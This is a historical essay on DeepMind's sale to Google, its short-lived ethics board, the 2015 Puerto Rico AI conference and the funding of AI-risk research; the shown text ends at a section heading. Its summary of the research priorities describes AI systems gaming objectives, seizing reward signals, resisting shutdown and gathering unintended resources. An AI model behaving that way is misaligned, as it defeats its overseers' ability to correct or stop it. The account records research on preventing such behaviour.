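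Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. An auction that year changed his mind. Geoffrey Hinton, a Toronto professor who had just shown how well neural networks could recognise objects in pictures, offered himself and two of his students to the highest bidder. DeepMind bid but soon dropped out. Google won at $44 million, and a start-up could not compete for researchers at such prices.

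Hodson reports that DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for its research by designing games. The founders could therefore set conditions for a sale, and Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating them. The founders insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI the company built. Suleyman wanted the board more than DeepMind's other leaders did, according to the LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography of Hassabis.

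Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, offered the founders a bigger payout than Google but would not accept the conditions. Tallinn later gave a similar account in The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (January 2017). He understood that Google's offer was not the best financially, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the promised board. He added that he had not known the details of the negotiations, although he was a DeepMind director until the sale.

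The best evidence that the founders cared about the conditions is that they turned down extra money. This evidence is imperfect, because Google also offered other things they wanted. DeepMind would operate as a separate entity and stay in London, with access to Google's computing power and a sympathetic boss in Page. The founders may have accepted the lower price partly for those reasons.

Google has never disclosed what it paid. The Information, a technology news site, reported more than $500 million at the time, Hodson gives $600 million, and Metz and colleagues give $650 million. The Guardian reported £400 million, which was about $660 million at the January 2014 exchange rate and so close to the highest of these figures. Some early reports said $400 million, possibly because someone confused pounds with dollars.

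Musk heard about the sale at the end of 2013 and tried to stop it. He and a friend, Luke Nosek, looked for money for a rival bid, and during a party in Los Angeles they spent an hour in an upstairs closet arguing with Hassabis over Skype. Isaacson quotes Musk telling Hassabis, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry." Hassabis sold to Google anyway. He seems to have trusted the contract to limit Larry Page's control, but Musk did not want Page to own the company on any terms.

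Hodson was the first to report details of that contract, five years later. According to a person familiar with the deal, the two sides signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drawn up by senior barristers in London, in the year before the purchase. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it was created, and Google could not take over that technology unilaterally. The source considered this solid legal protection. A second source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board.

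On this account, Google paid several hundred million dollars for DeepMind while giving up sole control of the most valuable thing the company might ever produce. Buyers would normally resist such a term, but Google may have found it easier to accept because it would apply only once AGI existed, and in 2014 DeepMind's best program played Atari games. Until then, the board could at most influence how Google used DeepMind's work.

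Enforcement is harder to judge without the text of the contract. Google owned all of DeepMind after the sale, so if the two companies were the only parties, Google would have controlled both sides, and DeepMind could have sued only with the approval of directors Google had appointed. The barristers may have solved this by giving the founders rights of their own, but Hodson does not describe any such clause.

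### The leak and the silence

The Information first reported the board on 26 January 2014, the day the acquisition became news. Its reporter Amir Efrati, citing two people familiar with the deal, wrote that Google had beaten Facebook to the purchase and had agreed to set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology. DeepMind's old directors had stepped down two days earlier, so the sale had gone through before outsiders could comment on its safeguards. Google did not confirm the board's existence when it announced the deal.

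Many people found the news funny or alarming. In *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*, Popular Science told readers sarcastically that they now had nothing to worry about, and admitted that it had no idea what the arrangement meant. The philosophers Lin and Selinger (2014) reviewed the rumours in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*. Google had bought seven robotics companies in December 2013 alone, including Boston Dynamics, which had contracts with the US military. Some people wondered whether Google was building a robot army or Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, but it might equally have wanted better search results. Lin and Selinger asked what had worried DeepMind enough to insist on an ethics board.

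Google had apparently not announced the ban on military use, though doing so could have answered the rumour about a robot army. Both critics and admirers of the board had to guess its purpose.

Hassabis acknowledged the board in interviews. In one that 9to5Google quoted, he said people at Google needed to be aware of the possible downsides of advanced AI. "We're still playing Atari games currently," he said, laughing, but he thought they were "on the first rungs of the ladder". He would not discuss the board's members. The Guardian asked DeepMind and Google about the board several times over three years and received one answer on the record.

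In January 2016, at a press conference about AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, Hassabis said that DeepMind had convened the board and that it was "progressing very well". He called it an internal board that discussed confidential matters. He said that its main purpose for now was to educate its members, and that nothing worth announcing had happened yet. A year later, a DeepMind spokesperson stressed the need to bring in independent experts from outside AI and to spend time getting them up to speed. Google and DeepMind still refused to name the board's members, describe what it discussed or confirm that it had officially met.

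Other companies were more open. Lucid.AI, a Texan start-up, had a public ethics board of six, including a Unicef official and a professor at Imperial College London. Suleyman seemed to accept that Google's arrangement was hard to justify. When asked in 2016 what gave Google the right to choose its board's members without oversight, he replied that he had said exactly the same to Page, according to Nature World News (2016). He also said Google's board would concentrate on fully general learning systems, which he thought were decades away.

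Descriptions of the board differ enough that it is hard to be sure what Google had promised.

| Source | The board's purpose | Its members |
|---|---|---|
| The Information, January 2014 | To prevent abuse of the technology | Not stated |
| Hassabis, January 2016 | To educate its members, for the time being | "Internal" |
| DeepMind's spokesperson, January 2017 | To apply experience of ethics in other fields to AI | Independent experts from outside AI, among others |
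| Tallinn, January 2017 | To oversee and advise DeepMind | Neutral |
| Hodson, 2019 | To control AGI once it exists | All three founders, others unnamed |
| Isaacson, 2023 | To be a "safety council" | Musk and others |
| Metz and colleagues, 2023 | To oversee AGI | Independent technologists and ethicists |

A board could be both internal and independent if it met in private and some of its members came from outside. But a board that teaches its members about AI is much weaker than one with legal control over AGI. DeepMind never told the public about the stronger version, though a company that wanted credit for its ethics would have had good reason to do so. When Hodson asked about the agreement, DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions.

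Bostrom defended the delay, telling the Guardian that the board was meant for long-term issues, so it was more important to set it up well than quickly. He said he could not think of another small group that had sold itself to a large company and set up a way to make sure the buyer used its inventions safely. His comment on the terms of the sale was fair, but he was generous about the three years of silence, since he admitted that he did not know what setting up the board involved inside Alphabet, Google's parent company since 2015.

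### The meeting at SpaceX

The board first met on 14 August 2015, more than eighteen months after the sale, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), a fuller reprint of the New York Times article, lists Google's founders, Page and Sergey Brin, and its chairman, Eric Schmidt, among those present. Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher at FHI who studied existential risk, also attended. Suleyman gave a presentation, and Isaacson adds that Hassabis was there.

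Musk brings the number of known participants to eight. Five worked for Google or DeepMind, two were technology investors, and one was an academic. Others may have attended whose names are not public, but on this evidence the meeting was a poor match for an independent board of technologists and ethicists, because much of the group consisted of people the board was supposed to restrain.

The founders said they were continuing their work and knew it carried serious risks. Suleyman's presentation, "The Pitchforkers Are Coming", was mostly about nearer-term problems. He expected AI to cause an explosion of disinformation and to replace so many jobs that the public would accuse Google of stealing people's livelihoods. He argued that Google would have to share its wealth and provide a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Musk agreed. Schmidt thought the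 worries were completely overblown, and Page said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed.

The participants had little to decide because DeepMind had no AGI for the board to control, and Google's leaders did not accept that even the nearer dangers required much action. Hassabis later explained that the members were still learning about the subject, which is consistent with this, although Page and Schmidt clearly had firm opinions already. The accounts of the meeting mention no vote, recommendation or plan for further work.

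Google's leaders had more to gain from exaggerating the power of AI than anyone else in the room, yet they played down its dangers. Like the AAAI panel, this is evidence against a general rule that people from industry warn about AI. But Page did believe AI would become powerful. At Musk's birthday party he had described a future in which people merged with intelligent machines, and many kinds of intelligence competed for resources until the best won. When Musk objected, Page accused him of being prejudiced in favour of his own species. An executive can make AI sound world-changing without warning about it, so the hype argument's assumption that warnings are the obvious form of hype is wrong.

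Ord's presence shows that at least one academic risk researcher had direct contact with the board. Whether he was a member, an adviser or a guest is unknown, as is whether Google paid him. His attendance is an industry tie, but it cannot explain why FHI worried about AI, because the institute had already turned to the subject by 2011. An academic who attends a confidential board also learns things about the company that an outside critic would want to know, and may not be free to repeat them.

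Bostrom does not appear in any account of the meeting, and his comments to the Guardian suggest that he had no inside knowledge of the board. Later in 2017, DeepMind opened a research unit called Ethics and Society, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Artificial intelligence, ethics and public confidence* lists him among the independent advisers who were to help oversee it. He had defended the company's silence earlier that year. That may simply have been his opinion, but readers of his later comments on DeepMind would need to know about his advisory role.

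The board never met again. Isaacson writes that Musk dismissed it as worthless and then began hosting dinners to discuss how to counter Google, which led him to found OpenAI with Sam Altman, a Silicon Valley investor. The dates make this sequence doubtful. Isaacson himself writes that Musk took his worries to President Obama in May 2015, three months before the board met. He also dates the quarrel at the birthday party to 2013, but Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two of the guests, date it to July 2015. They place the dinner that led to OpenAI a few weeks after the party, at about the time of the board meeting. Musk may already have been planning a rival laboratory when he met with Page and Hassabis at SpaceX.

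By December 2015, Musk and Hoffman were both backing OpenAI, a competitor of DeepMind. A second meeting of the same group would have been very awkward, because DeepMind would have had to discuss confidential research in front of them. Google could have replaced them with people who had no stake in AI, but no account suggests that it did, and its leaders had shown little enthusiasm for the board from the start. The rivalry is therefore a better explanation for why this group stopped meeting than for why Google didn't appoint a new one.

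In January 2016, Hassabis told reporters that the board was progressing very well. It had met once, five months earlier, and two of the attendees had since helped launch a rival to DeepMind. He may still have been hoping to revive the board, but his answer was misleading, and reporters had no way of knowing that.

### Later attempts at independence

DeepMind's founders, who had asked in 2013 for outsiders to supervise Google, kept looking for a way to limit its control. After Google reorganised itself under Alphabet in 2015, Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become a separate company in the group, but senior executives considered AI too important to let go. In 2017 the founders tried to break away. According to ABS News Service, Google responded by raising the pay and share awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed. Talks about independence continued until they failed in 2021. The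 Verge, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that a council staffed mostly by senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work from then on.

DeepMind had also set up a much more open panel for its work with British hospitals. It named the members, who included the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, and Suleyman promised they would be unpaid and free to speak in public. The panel first met in June 2016. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 over concerns that the panel was more window-dressing than oversight, according to Hodson's sources. They said Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for powers like those of a company's non-executive directors. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this, and the panel's chair, Julian Huppert, argued that the freedom to speak openly made the panel more radical than Bracken had expected. In November 2018 Google announced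 that it was absorbing the health division, after DeepMind had given its partner hospitals three days' notice.

The ban on military use did not last either. In 2018 Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it removed that pledge in February 2025. Alexander Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, describes what happened next in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). Early in 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow any lawful use of their systems. About 250 Google staff signed a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal that crossed basic limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner also sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language that military-law experts had praised. Hassabis passed it to policy staff, and nothing came of it. Google signed in the spring without firm restrictions on either use, and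 Turner resigned. Turner campaigned for those limits and lost, so his account may be one-sided, but the contract itself goes against what DeepMind's founders demanded in 2013. It is unclear whether Google ever formally cancelled that condition of the sale.

### Safeguard, bargaining chip or publicity

Publicity is the weakest explanation for the original promise. Google and DeepMind did not announce the board, and the public heard about it only because two people talked to a reporter. Someone could have arranged the leak, but the companies then passed up chances to benefit from it for three years. They published no list of eminent members, although one would have been easy to assemble, as CSER had done within months of its launch. The news that DeepMind needed an ethics board did make a company with an Atari-playing program sound formidable, which fits the hype argument. But it also brought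 Google mockery and rumours about killer robots, and Google did little to encourage either.

The founders seem to have accepted less money in order to get the board, so they probably weren't using it to bargain for a higher price. There is stronger evidence that they were bargaining for freedom from Google. A board that included all three of them and controlled AGI would have let them keep a large say over the technology after the sale, and Hassabis spent the following years seeking independence in other ways.

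DeepMind's founders could have wanted control of the company and still been sincerely worried about AI. Hassabis believed that AGI would be safest in the hands of a single careful project, so he would have seen keeping DeepMind out of Google's control as a safety measure. Legg had warned about AI before he co-founded DeepMind, and Suleyman argued for sharing Google's wealth in front of the people who owned most of it. Before the sale, the evidence that Hassabis was worried came mainly from other people's recollections and a lunch that brought him an investor. His decision to turn down Facebook's larger payout is better evidence, because it cost him money.

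The two motives can be partly separated by looking at how the founders treated outsiders who wanted power over DeepMind itself. If they wanted a safeguard against anyone misusing AI, they should have accepted limits on themselves as well as on Google. Hodson's account of Bracken's resignation suggests that Suleyman, the strongest supporter of the ethics board, was unwilling to accept such limits from the health panel. DeepMind disputes this account, and the comparison is imperfect because software that warns doctors about failing kidneys is not AGI. Still, the account fits founders who trusted themselves and distrusted Google better than it fits founders who thought nobody should have unchecked control.

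Google probably agreed for simpler reasons. It wanted DeepMind, Facebook was bidding more, and Google did not expect to have to keep a promise about AGI for decades. Page could accept the founders' terms without sharing their fears, and at SpaceX he showed that he did not share even the milder ones.

The board became useful as publicity later, after the leak had made it known. Senior people at DeepMind cited it as one of the ways the company was trying to "lead the way" on AI ethics, after it had stopped meeting. They could do this because of the same secrecy that makes publicity an unlikely motive in 2014. If DeepMind had published the board's membership and meeting dates, any reporter at the AlphaGo press conference could have asked why it had met only once and why two of the people at that meeting were now backing OpenAI.

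## The January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico

From 2 to 5 January 2015, FLI, then less than a year old, held a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" in San Juan, Puerto Rico. It invited DeepMind's founders, Elon Musk and most of the academics who had warned about AI, and they attended seven months before DeepMind's ethics board held its only meeting at SpaceX. Industry was more visible here than in any earlier case, because company staff helped plan the conference as well as attending it. The conference led to an open letter and a list of research priorities, which we can search for signs of company influence.

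### The organisers and their rules

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted the people who build AI to talk to experts in economics, law and ethics, and to agree on research that would increase the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), it kept the press out so that people could speak candidly, and it did not publicise the event until afterwards. It also used a stricter version of the Chatham House Rule. The rule normally lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting as long as they don't reveal who said it, but FLI let nobody share a talk or a remark without the speaker's permission. This probably made it easier for company employees to speak freely, but outsiders know only which subjects the participants discussed and very little of what they said.

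Tallinn provided the funding and organisational support together with FLI and CSER, both of which he had co-founded. FLI does not list any company among the supporters or state any amounts.

Eleven people sat on the scientific organising committee, and five of them worked for companies. Google employed four of the five: Peter Norvig, its director of research, and Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman of DeepMind, which Google owned. The fifth, Eric Horvitz, worked at Microsoft. The other six members were academics: Russell, Selman, Tegmark, the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the Padua computer scientist Francesca Rossi, and Murray Shanahan, a professor of robotics at Imperial College London. FLI described Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman as founders of DeepMind and did not mention Google's ownership.

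Some committee members may only have lent their names, as most of CSER's advisers did. A separate group of seven, mostly from FLI, made the local arrangements. Even so, the committee is a clear change from 2009, when one Microsoft employee, Horvitz, and one professor, Selman, co-chaired the AAAI panel. Both were on the new committee.

### Who attended

FLI's two records of attendance are a booklet of 77 short biographies and the list of 79 names under the group photograph. Seventy-two people appear in both, so there are 84 people in all. In FLI's review of the year, *2015*, Conn (2015) put the number of participants at about 80.

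The table below sorts the 84 by their main employer in January 2015, using these rules:

- Anyone on either list counts as a participant, although a few people with biographies may not have come.
- The employer is the one in the biography or, if that is missing or out of date, the one in the programme or the open letter.
- Students count with their universities, and so do the staff of FHI and CSER.
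- Founders and partners count with their firms, and Tallinn counts as an investor.

| Main employer | Biographies | Photograph | Either list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 43 | 42 | 43 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| Other companies | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Investment firms and investors | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Non-profits | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Unclear | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 77 | 79 | 84 |

Companies and investors therefore account for 24 of the 84, or 29%. If all eight people in the "unclear" row also worked for companies, the share would be 38%. Academics were the largest group in either case, but Google had more people there than any university. MIT and Oxford came next, with seven each.

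Four of Google's eleven attendees had jobs outside AI research. Kent Walker was the company's general counsel, Betsy Masiello managed public policy, Charina Choi led executive communications for the research division, and Steve Crossan ran social-impact work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. One of the sessions was about law, and Google may have expected the discussion to affect regulation or its reputation, since it had little need to send its most senior lawyer to learn about research priorities.

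Both founders of Vicarious, an AI start-up, also attended, as did Musk, his Tesla co-founder JB Straubel, and two people from Founders Fund, Thiel's investment firm. Scott Phoenix, one of the Vicarious founders, had been an entrepreneur in residence at Founders Fund. The other attendees from companies included a director of the consultancy McKinsey and the founders of several small technology firms.

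The biographies printed by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) are an unreliable guide to who worked where. Laurent Orseau's begins with his post as an associate professor in Paris and mentions only in its last sentence that he had been a research scientist at Google DeepMind since September 2014. Legg's covers his doctorate but omits DeepMind, and the one for Dileep George, the other founder of Vicarious, names only his previous company. Joscha Bach's has the opposite problem, describing him as an entrepreneur in Berlin when both the programme and the open letter place him at MIT. Carelessness is the likely explanation, because FLI's own programme gives the company affiliations of Legg and George.

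Horvitz and Norvig sat on the committee but appear on neither list, so they probably did not attend. Adding them would raise the share of company people only slightly, to 26 of 86, or 30%. But without Horvitz, who had helped to organise the meeting, Microsoft had no identifiable employee there.

Counting people by their main employer also leaves out smaller industry ties. Brynjolfsson was a director or adviser of several technology firms, the economist Robin Hanson was chief scientist of a prediction-market company, and the Cambridge researcher Adrian Weller was an active angel investor. The table counts all three as academics, and nothing in their biographies suggests that any of them would have gained from talk of superintelligence.

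Counted the same way, between one and five of the AAAI panel's twenty-five members came from companies. People from industry made up a larger share of the attendees at the 2015 conference, and most of them came from firms that were trying to build advanced AI or had invested in it.

### Who spoke about what

The programme had five sessions, separated by long breaks for discussion on the beach.

| Session | Speakers | Company people on the panel |
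|---|---|---|
| Overview | Ryan Calo, Brynjolfsson, Richard Sutton, Russell | No panel |
| Economic impact | Andrew McAfee, James Manyika (McKinsey), Michael Osborne | Phoenix (Vicarious) |
| Creating human-level AI | Hassabis (Google DeepMind), George (Vicarious), Tom Mitchell | Richard Mallah (Cambridge Semantics) |
| Intelligence explosion | Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn, Musk (SpaceX and Tesla) | Legg (Google DeepMind) |
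| Law and ethics | Joshua Greene, Heather Roff Perkins, David Vladeck | Walker (Google) |

Academics gave twelve of the seventeen talks. Speakers from companies were concentrated in the session on how and when people might create human-level AI, where they gave two of the three talks. The organisers asked speakers in that session to leave machines' goals, ethics and the consequences of success until the afternoon. Hassabis therefore spoke about building AGI, as he had at the Singularity Summit in 2010, and Legg joined the panel on its dangers. FLI posted slides for thirteen of the talks, but not for those by Hassabis or Musk.

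The afternoon session was about whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction", and what people could do to make a good outcome more likely. Of its four speakers, Bostrom and Selman were professors, and Tallinn and Musk were former DeepMind shareholders.

Tallinn's talk is one of the few whose contents the press covered. Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds* (2015) reported that he described a lunch where Hassabis showed him a program playing the arcade game Breakout. The program's efficiency shocked him. He admired the achievement but saw in it "a toy model of how an AI disaster would begin", because the ability had appeared so suddenly.

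The anecdote makes DeepMind's technology sound both impressive and frightening, so it would have supported the hype argument if Tallinn had told it to investors in 2012. But by 2015 he had no known shares to promote, and Google did not help spread the story; it would not let Wired interview Hassabis.

Wired also reported that Tallinn introduced himself to Hassabis in 2011, after hearing him speak at an AI conference, and invested soon afterwards. The conference may have been the one FHI held in Oxford that January. If so, DeepMind gained an investor at an academic meeting on AI risk as well as at the Singularity Summit.

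The law session is the only one whose published description plainly states industry's interests. The first question it listed was how to improve legislation "to best protect the AI industry and consumers". It also included the complaint that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual deaths on American roads, their makers would receive 16,000 lawsuits and no thank-you notes. Google was developing such cars, and its general counsel was on the panel. But all three speakers were academics, and one of them, Vladeck, had spent nearly four years running consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The joke about lawsuits also appears in the research priorities, with different figures.

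### The open letter

FLI published the open letter on Sunday 11 January, after participants signed it at the conference. In its few paragraphs, the signatories wrote that AI research was progressing steadily and that its effects on society would probably grow. They recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

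The letter comes closest to a warning with the phrase "potential pitfalls". It does not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control, and it does not use the word "risk". It does raise the possibility that AI could help eradicate disease and poverty. In *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, written for Bloomberg Businessweek, Brustein (2023) called the tone of the documents from Puerto Rico "predominantly upbeat".

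Newspapers and websites took a much less upbeat tone than the letter, as they had with the AAAI panel. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015) described the letter as a pledge to coordinate progress so that AI would not grow beyond humanity's control, though the signatories had made no such pledge. The coverage made the academics and companies seem far more alarmed than the letter did.

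### The research priorities

The detailed proposals are in a separate document, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) drafted as *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*. More than half of it is about the near term. It covers unemployment and inequality, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, and four kinds of computer science research:

- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
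- Validity means making sure that those requirements don't lead to unwanted behaviour.
- Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping people able to correct a system after it has started working.

A system can pass the first test and fail the second. Engineers prove that if the environment meets assumptions φ, the system's behaviour meets requirements ψ. The proof doesn't help if φ is false in the real world or ψ was a poor choice. Russell and his co-drafters gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. This behaviour meets ψ but doesn't give the owner the clean floor they wanted.

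The long-term section applies the same four headings to AI that might surpass people at most mental tasks. Verification becomes harder if a system can rewrite itself, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits how far a formal system can be used to verify another system as powerful as itself. Validity becomes harder because nobody can write down everything people value. A very capable machine that learns from rewards may also find ways to take control of the reward signal. Under security, the drafters suggested "containers" that would limit what a badly designed AI could do to the outside world.

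The section on control comes closest to Bostrom's concerns. A system pursuing almost any task has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot finish the task afterwards. For similar reasons, it may gather resources that its designers never meant it to have. The drafters wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals.

They did not claim that such machines were likely, only that few researchers could confidently call the probability negligible, given how badly experts had done at similar predictions. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, and Britain's Astronomer Royal called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956. A modest investment in research was therefore justified in the same way as home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. This avoided a quarrel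 with the AAAI panel, because people who think a disaster unlikely can still insure against it. But the comparison cannot show how much to spend. An insurer knows roughly how often houses burn down and pays out when one does, whereas nobody knew the odds of losing control of AI or whether the research would help.

Most of what the documents leave out concerns companies. Neither proposes slowing AI down, limiting what companies may build or making them disclose their work. The drafters raised questions about policy, including whether governments could enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, but did not answer them. They suggested judging a policy partly by whether it avoided stifling desirable technology. They did not discuss competition between laboratories, although representatives of DeepMind and Vicarious had spoken in San Juan about how to create human-level AI.

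### Who wrote and signed them

None of the three drafters worked for a company. Russell was at Berkeley, Tegmark at MIT and Dewey at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which credits the three with the first draft of the letter as well. Dewey still held the fellowship that Alexander Tamas funded. Two others, János Kramár of FLI and Mallah, gave "major input". Mallah belonged to FLI but worked for the software firm Cambridge Semantics.

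The drafters also thanked seventeen people by name for feedback. Four of them (Hassabis, Horvitz, George and Manyika) worked for companies. Hassabis and Horvitz also served on the organising committee, so they had two ways to influence the text.

The drafters had begun work on the priorities before the conference in San Juan, although Conn calls them its key product. The bibliography lists a website they consulted on 27 November 2014, more than five weeks earlier. The participants probably commented on an existing draft, which makes it less likely that they, whether from companies or elsewhere, decided its main contents.

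CSER counted more than 70 signatories on the day the open letter was published. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) highlighted both founders of Vicarious, all three founders of DeepMind and about half a dozen other Google staff. Later that year AI Magazine, the AAAI's journal, printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with the names of about 110 of its earliest signatories. Fifteen of them worked for Google or DeepMind, including Geoffrey Hinton, who was also a professor at Toronto. The head of Facebook's AI laboratory signed, as did two people each from IBM and Microsoft. More than 8,000 people eventually signed.

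Conn wrote that "essentially everyone" at the conference had signed by the end. The printed list includes 67 of the 84 participants, or 80%, so this is a slight exaggeration unless others signed later. Three of Google's eleven participants are missing from the list: Walker (the general counsel), Masiello (the policy manager) and Nancy Chang (a researcher). Walker and Masiello may have been avoiding anything that looked like a commitment by Google. But Vladeck, a law professor who had no such worry, is also missing, as are Hanson and Sutton.

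The list of signatories also suggests either that opinion had moved a long way since 2009 or that signing the letter committed people to little. Eight of the AAAI panel's twenty-five members signed, including both chairs. So did Itamar Arel and Vernor Vinge, who had replied to the panel's report.

### Did the companies soften the text?

Russell and Tegmark had spoken more plainly eight months earlier, when they joined Hawking and Wilczek in a public call for research on the risks of AI. The letter used the word "pitfalls" instead of "risks". The University of Washington, in *UW’s Calo, Weld advocate research for ‘robust, beneficial’ artificial intelligence* (2015), described FLI as an organisation working to reduce existential risks, with a current focus on human-level AI. FLI's founders left that purpose out of their letter. They had five company employees on the organising committee and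 wanted signatures from Google, Facebook and IBM, so a critic could reasonably suspect that they toned the letter down to suit industry.

The priorities document gives some support to a different explanation. Its most alarming sentence, quoted from Horvitz's memo for his Stanford study, is about superintelligences that do not act as people wish and ends with the possibility that "such powerful systems would threaten humanity." The drafters set it beside a passage about overall scepticism towards an intelligence explosion, taken from the AAAI panel's report by Horvitz and Selman. Horvitz, a Microsoft employee, therefore supplied the document's strongest warning and part of its strongest reassurance, and the academics chose to quote both.

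The drafters also had to persuade other academics. They called their document "a natural continuation" of efforts such as the AAAI panel, which had asked for some of the same research. Warning of extinction would probably have lost them some of the professors who had dismissed the idea in 2009. Even without such a warning, the document met resistance. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) added a paragraph to the conclusion of the published version of *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, "vigorously" rejecting the charge that their agenda was "anti-AI". If the drafters expected that charge, they had a good reason to write about benefits first, regardless of Google's place on the committee.

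FLI's July 2015 open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons provides a rough comparison. Conn lists Hassabis, Horvitz, Norvig and Facebook's Yann LeCun among those who signed, so senior company researchers were willing to sign a firm demand within months of the Puerto Rico letter. This demand was easy for Hassabis to support, since he had insisted on a ban on military use when he sold DeepMind. Nobody wrote a letter asking Google to let outsiders inspect its work on AGI, which would have been a much better test of what company staff would sign.

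Company influence is most plausible in the omission of limits on companies. Hassabis and Horvitz did not need to strike anything out if the drafters already knew which proposals would lose them signatures. But Bostrom's and Price's institutes had not demanded such limits either. The 23 January version of the priorities already includes the reviewers' feedback, so comparing it with the published article cannot show what Hassabis or Horvitz changed. On the available evidence, the academics' own caution is enough to explain the wording, though company pressure could also have contributed without leaving a record.

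The letter's mildness fits poorly with the hype argument. Five company employees helped organise a conference on the future of AI, and several of them would have gained if the public had seen AGI as close and terrifying. Yet the letter they signed described progress as steady and called for research. If any part of the letter promoted their business, it was the passage about disease and poverty, or the remark that even small improvements in performance were now worth large sums of money.

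### From San Juan to OpenAI

Musk presented himself as following the scientists' lead. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he told Wired, adding that he agreed with them. He gave FLI $10 million for research grants that month, and in December he helped start OpenAI.

Ilya Sutskever, who attended the conference as a Google research scientist, also joined the new laboratory. He was one of the two students Google had acquired with Hinton at the 2012 auction. In December, OpenAI announced Sutskever as its research director and Musk as co-chair and one of the donors. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* names both men among OpenAI's four co-founders. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor who had signed the letter but is on neither list of participants, became an adviser.

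A stake in OpenAI cannot explain why Musk or Sutskever signed, because OpenAI did not exist in January and began as a non-profit without shares. But Musk already wanted to prevent Google from controlling AGI. At the San Juan conference, where Google had the largest delegation, he spoke about the dangers of an intelligence explosion. Eleven months later, Sutskever, who had been a Google researcher, was directing research at OpenAI, Musk's competing laboratory.

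## Technology fortunes and company money as sources of funding

Musk's $10 million for FLI was more than FHI had received from its main funders in ten years, and it did not come from a company. Amlin, which sold reinsurance, is the only company known to have made a large grant to FHI, CSER or FLI in these years. Charities and public bodies paid for some of the work on AI risk, and much of the remaining money came from people who had grown rich in computing or internet businesses. A critic can reasonably ask whether their gifts were indirect industry funding.

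Gifts from personal technology fortunes were not literally company money, and a private donor doesn't have to justify a gift to shareholders, as a company's managers might have to. But if the donor still owns part of an AI company, research that changes the company's value also changes the donor's wealth.

### Three questions about a gift

1. Did the donor have a stake in a company developing AI, as an owner or an employee, at the time of the gift or while the recipients were spending it?
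2. Could the findings have changed the value of that stake?
3. Could the donor steer the work, by choosing its subject, the people who did it or what they concluded?

A personal gift works like company funding only if all three answers are yes. Donors without a stake may still push researchers towards their own opinions, but they don't profit from it. If donors have a stake but can't influence the research, they can't act on their financial interest. The second question is the hardest to answer, because a paper that finds AI dangerous could raise a company's value by making its technology look powerful, or lower it by inviting regulation.

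| Donor and gift | Stake in a company developing AI | Could findings change its value? | Could the donor steer the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Martin, FHI, from 2005 | None known | No | A little, through his interest in it |
| Alexander Tamas, FHI fellowship, 2012 | Possibly, through internet shares | Hardly | Over the subject |
| Jaan Tallinn, CSER, 2012 | DeepMind | Possibly | Yes, as a founder |
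| Jaan Tallinn, Puerto Rico conference, 2015 | None known | No | Yes, as a founder of FLI |
| Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, CSER, about 2014 | None known | No | No sign of it |
| Peter Thiel, Singularity Institute | DeepMind, after his first gifts | Hardly | No sign of it beyond choosing the recipient |
| Elon Musk, FLI grants, 2015 | Tesla and Vicarious | Slightly | Over the subject and timetable |
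| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, FLI grants, 2015 | Facebook and Vicarious | Slightly | Partly, through their staff |
| Eric and Mary Horvitz, Stanford, 2014 | Microsoft | Yes, through regulation | Yes, from a committee seat |
| Amlin, FHI, 2013 (company money, for comparison) | None known | No | Yes, it set the question |

Horvitz's gift comes closest to a clear yes on all three questions, followed by Tallinn's gift to CSER. For Amlin's grant, the only company money in the table, the answer to the first two questions is no. The type of funder, company or individual, is therefore a poor guide to whether that funder could profit from research on AI risk.

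### Elon Musk and the FLI grants

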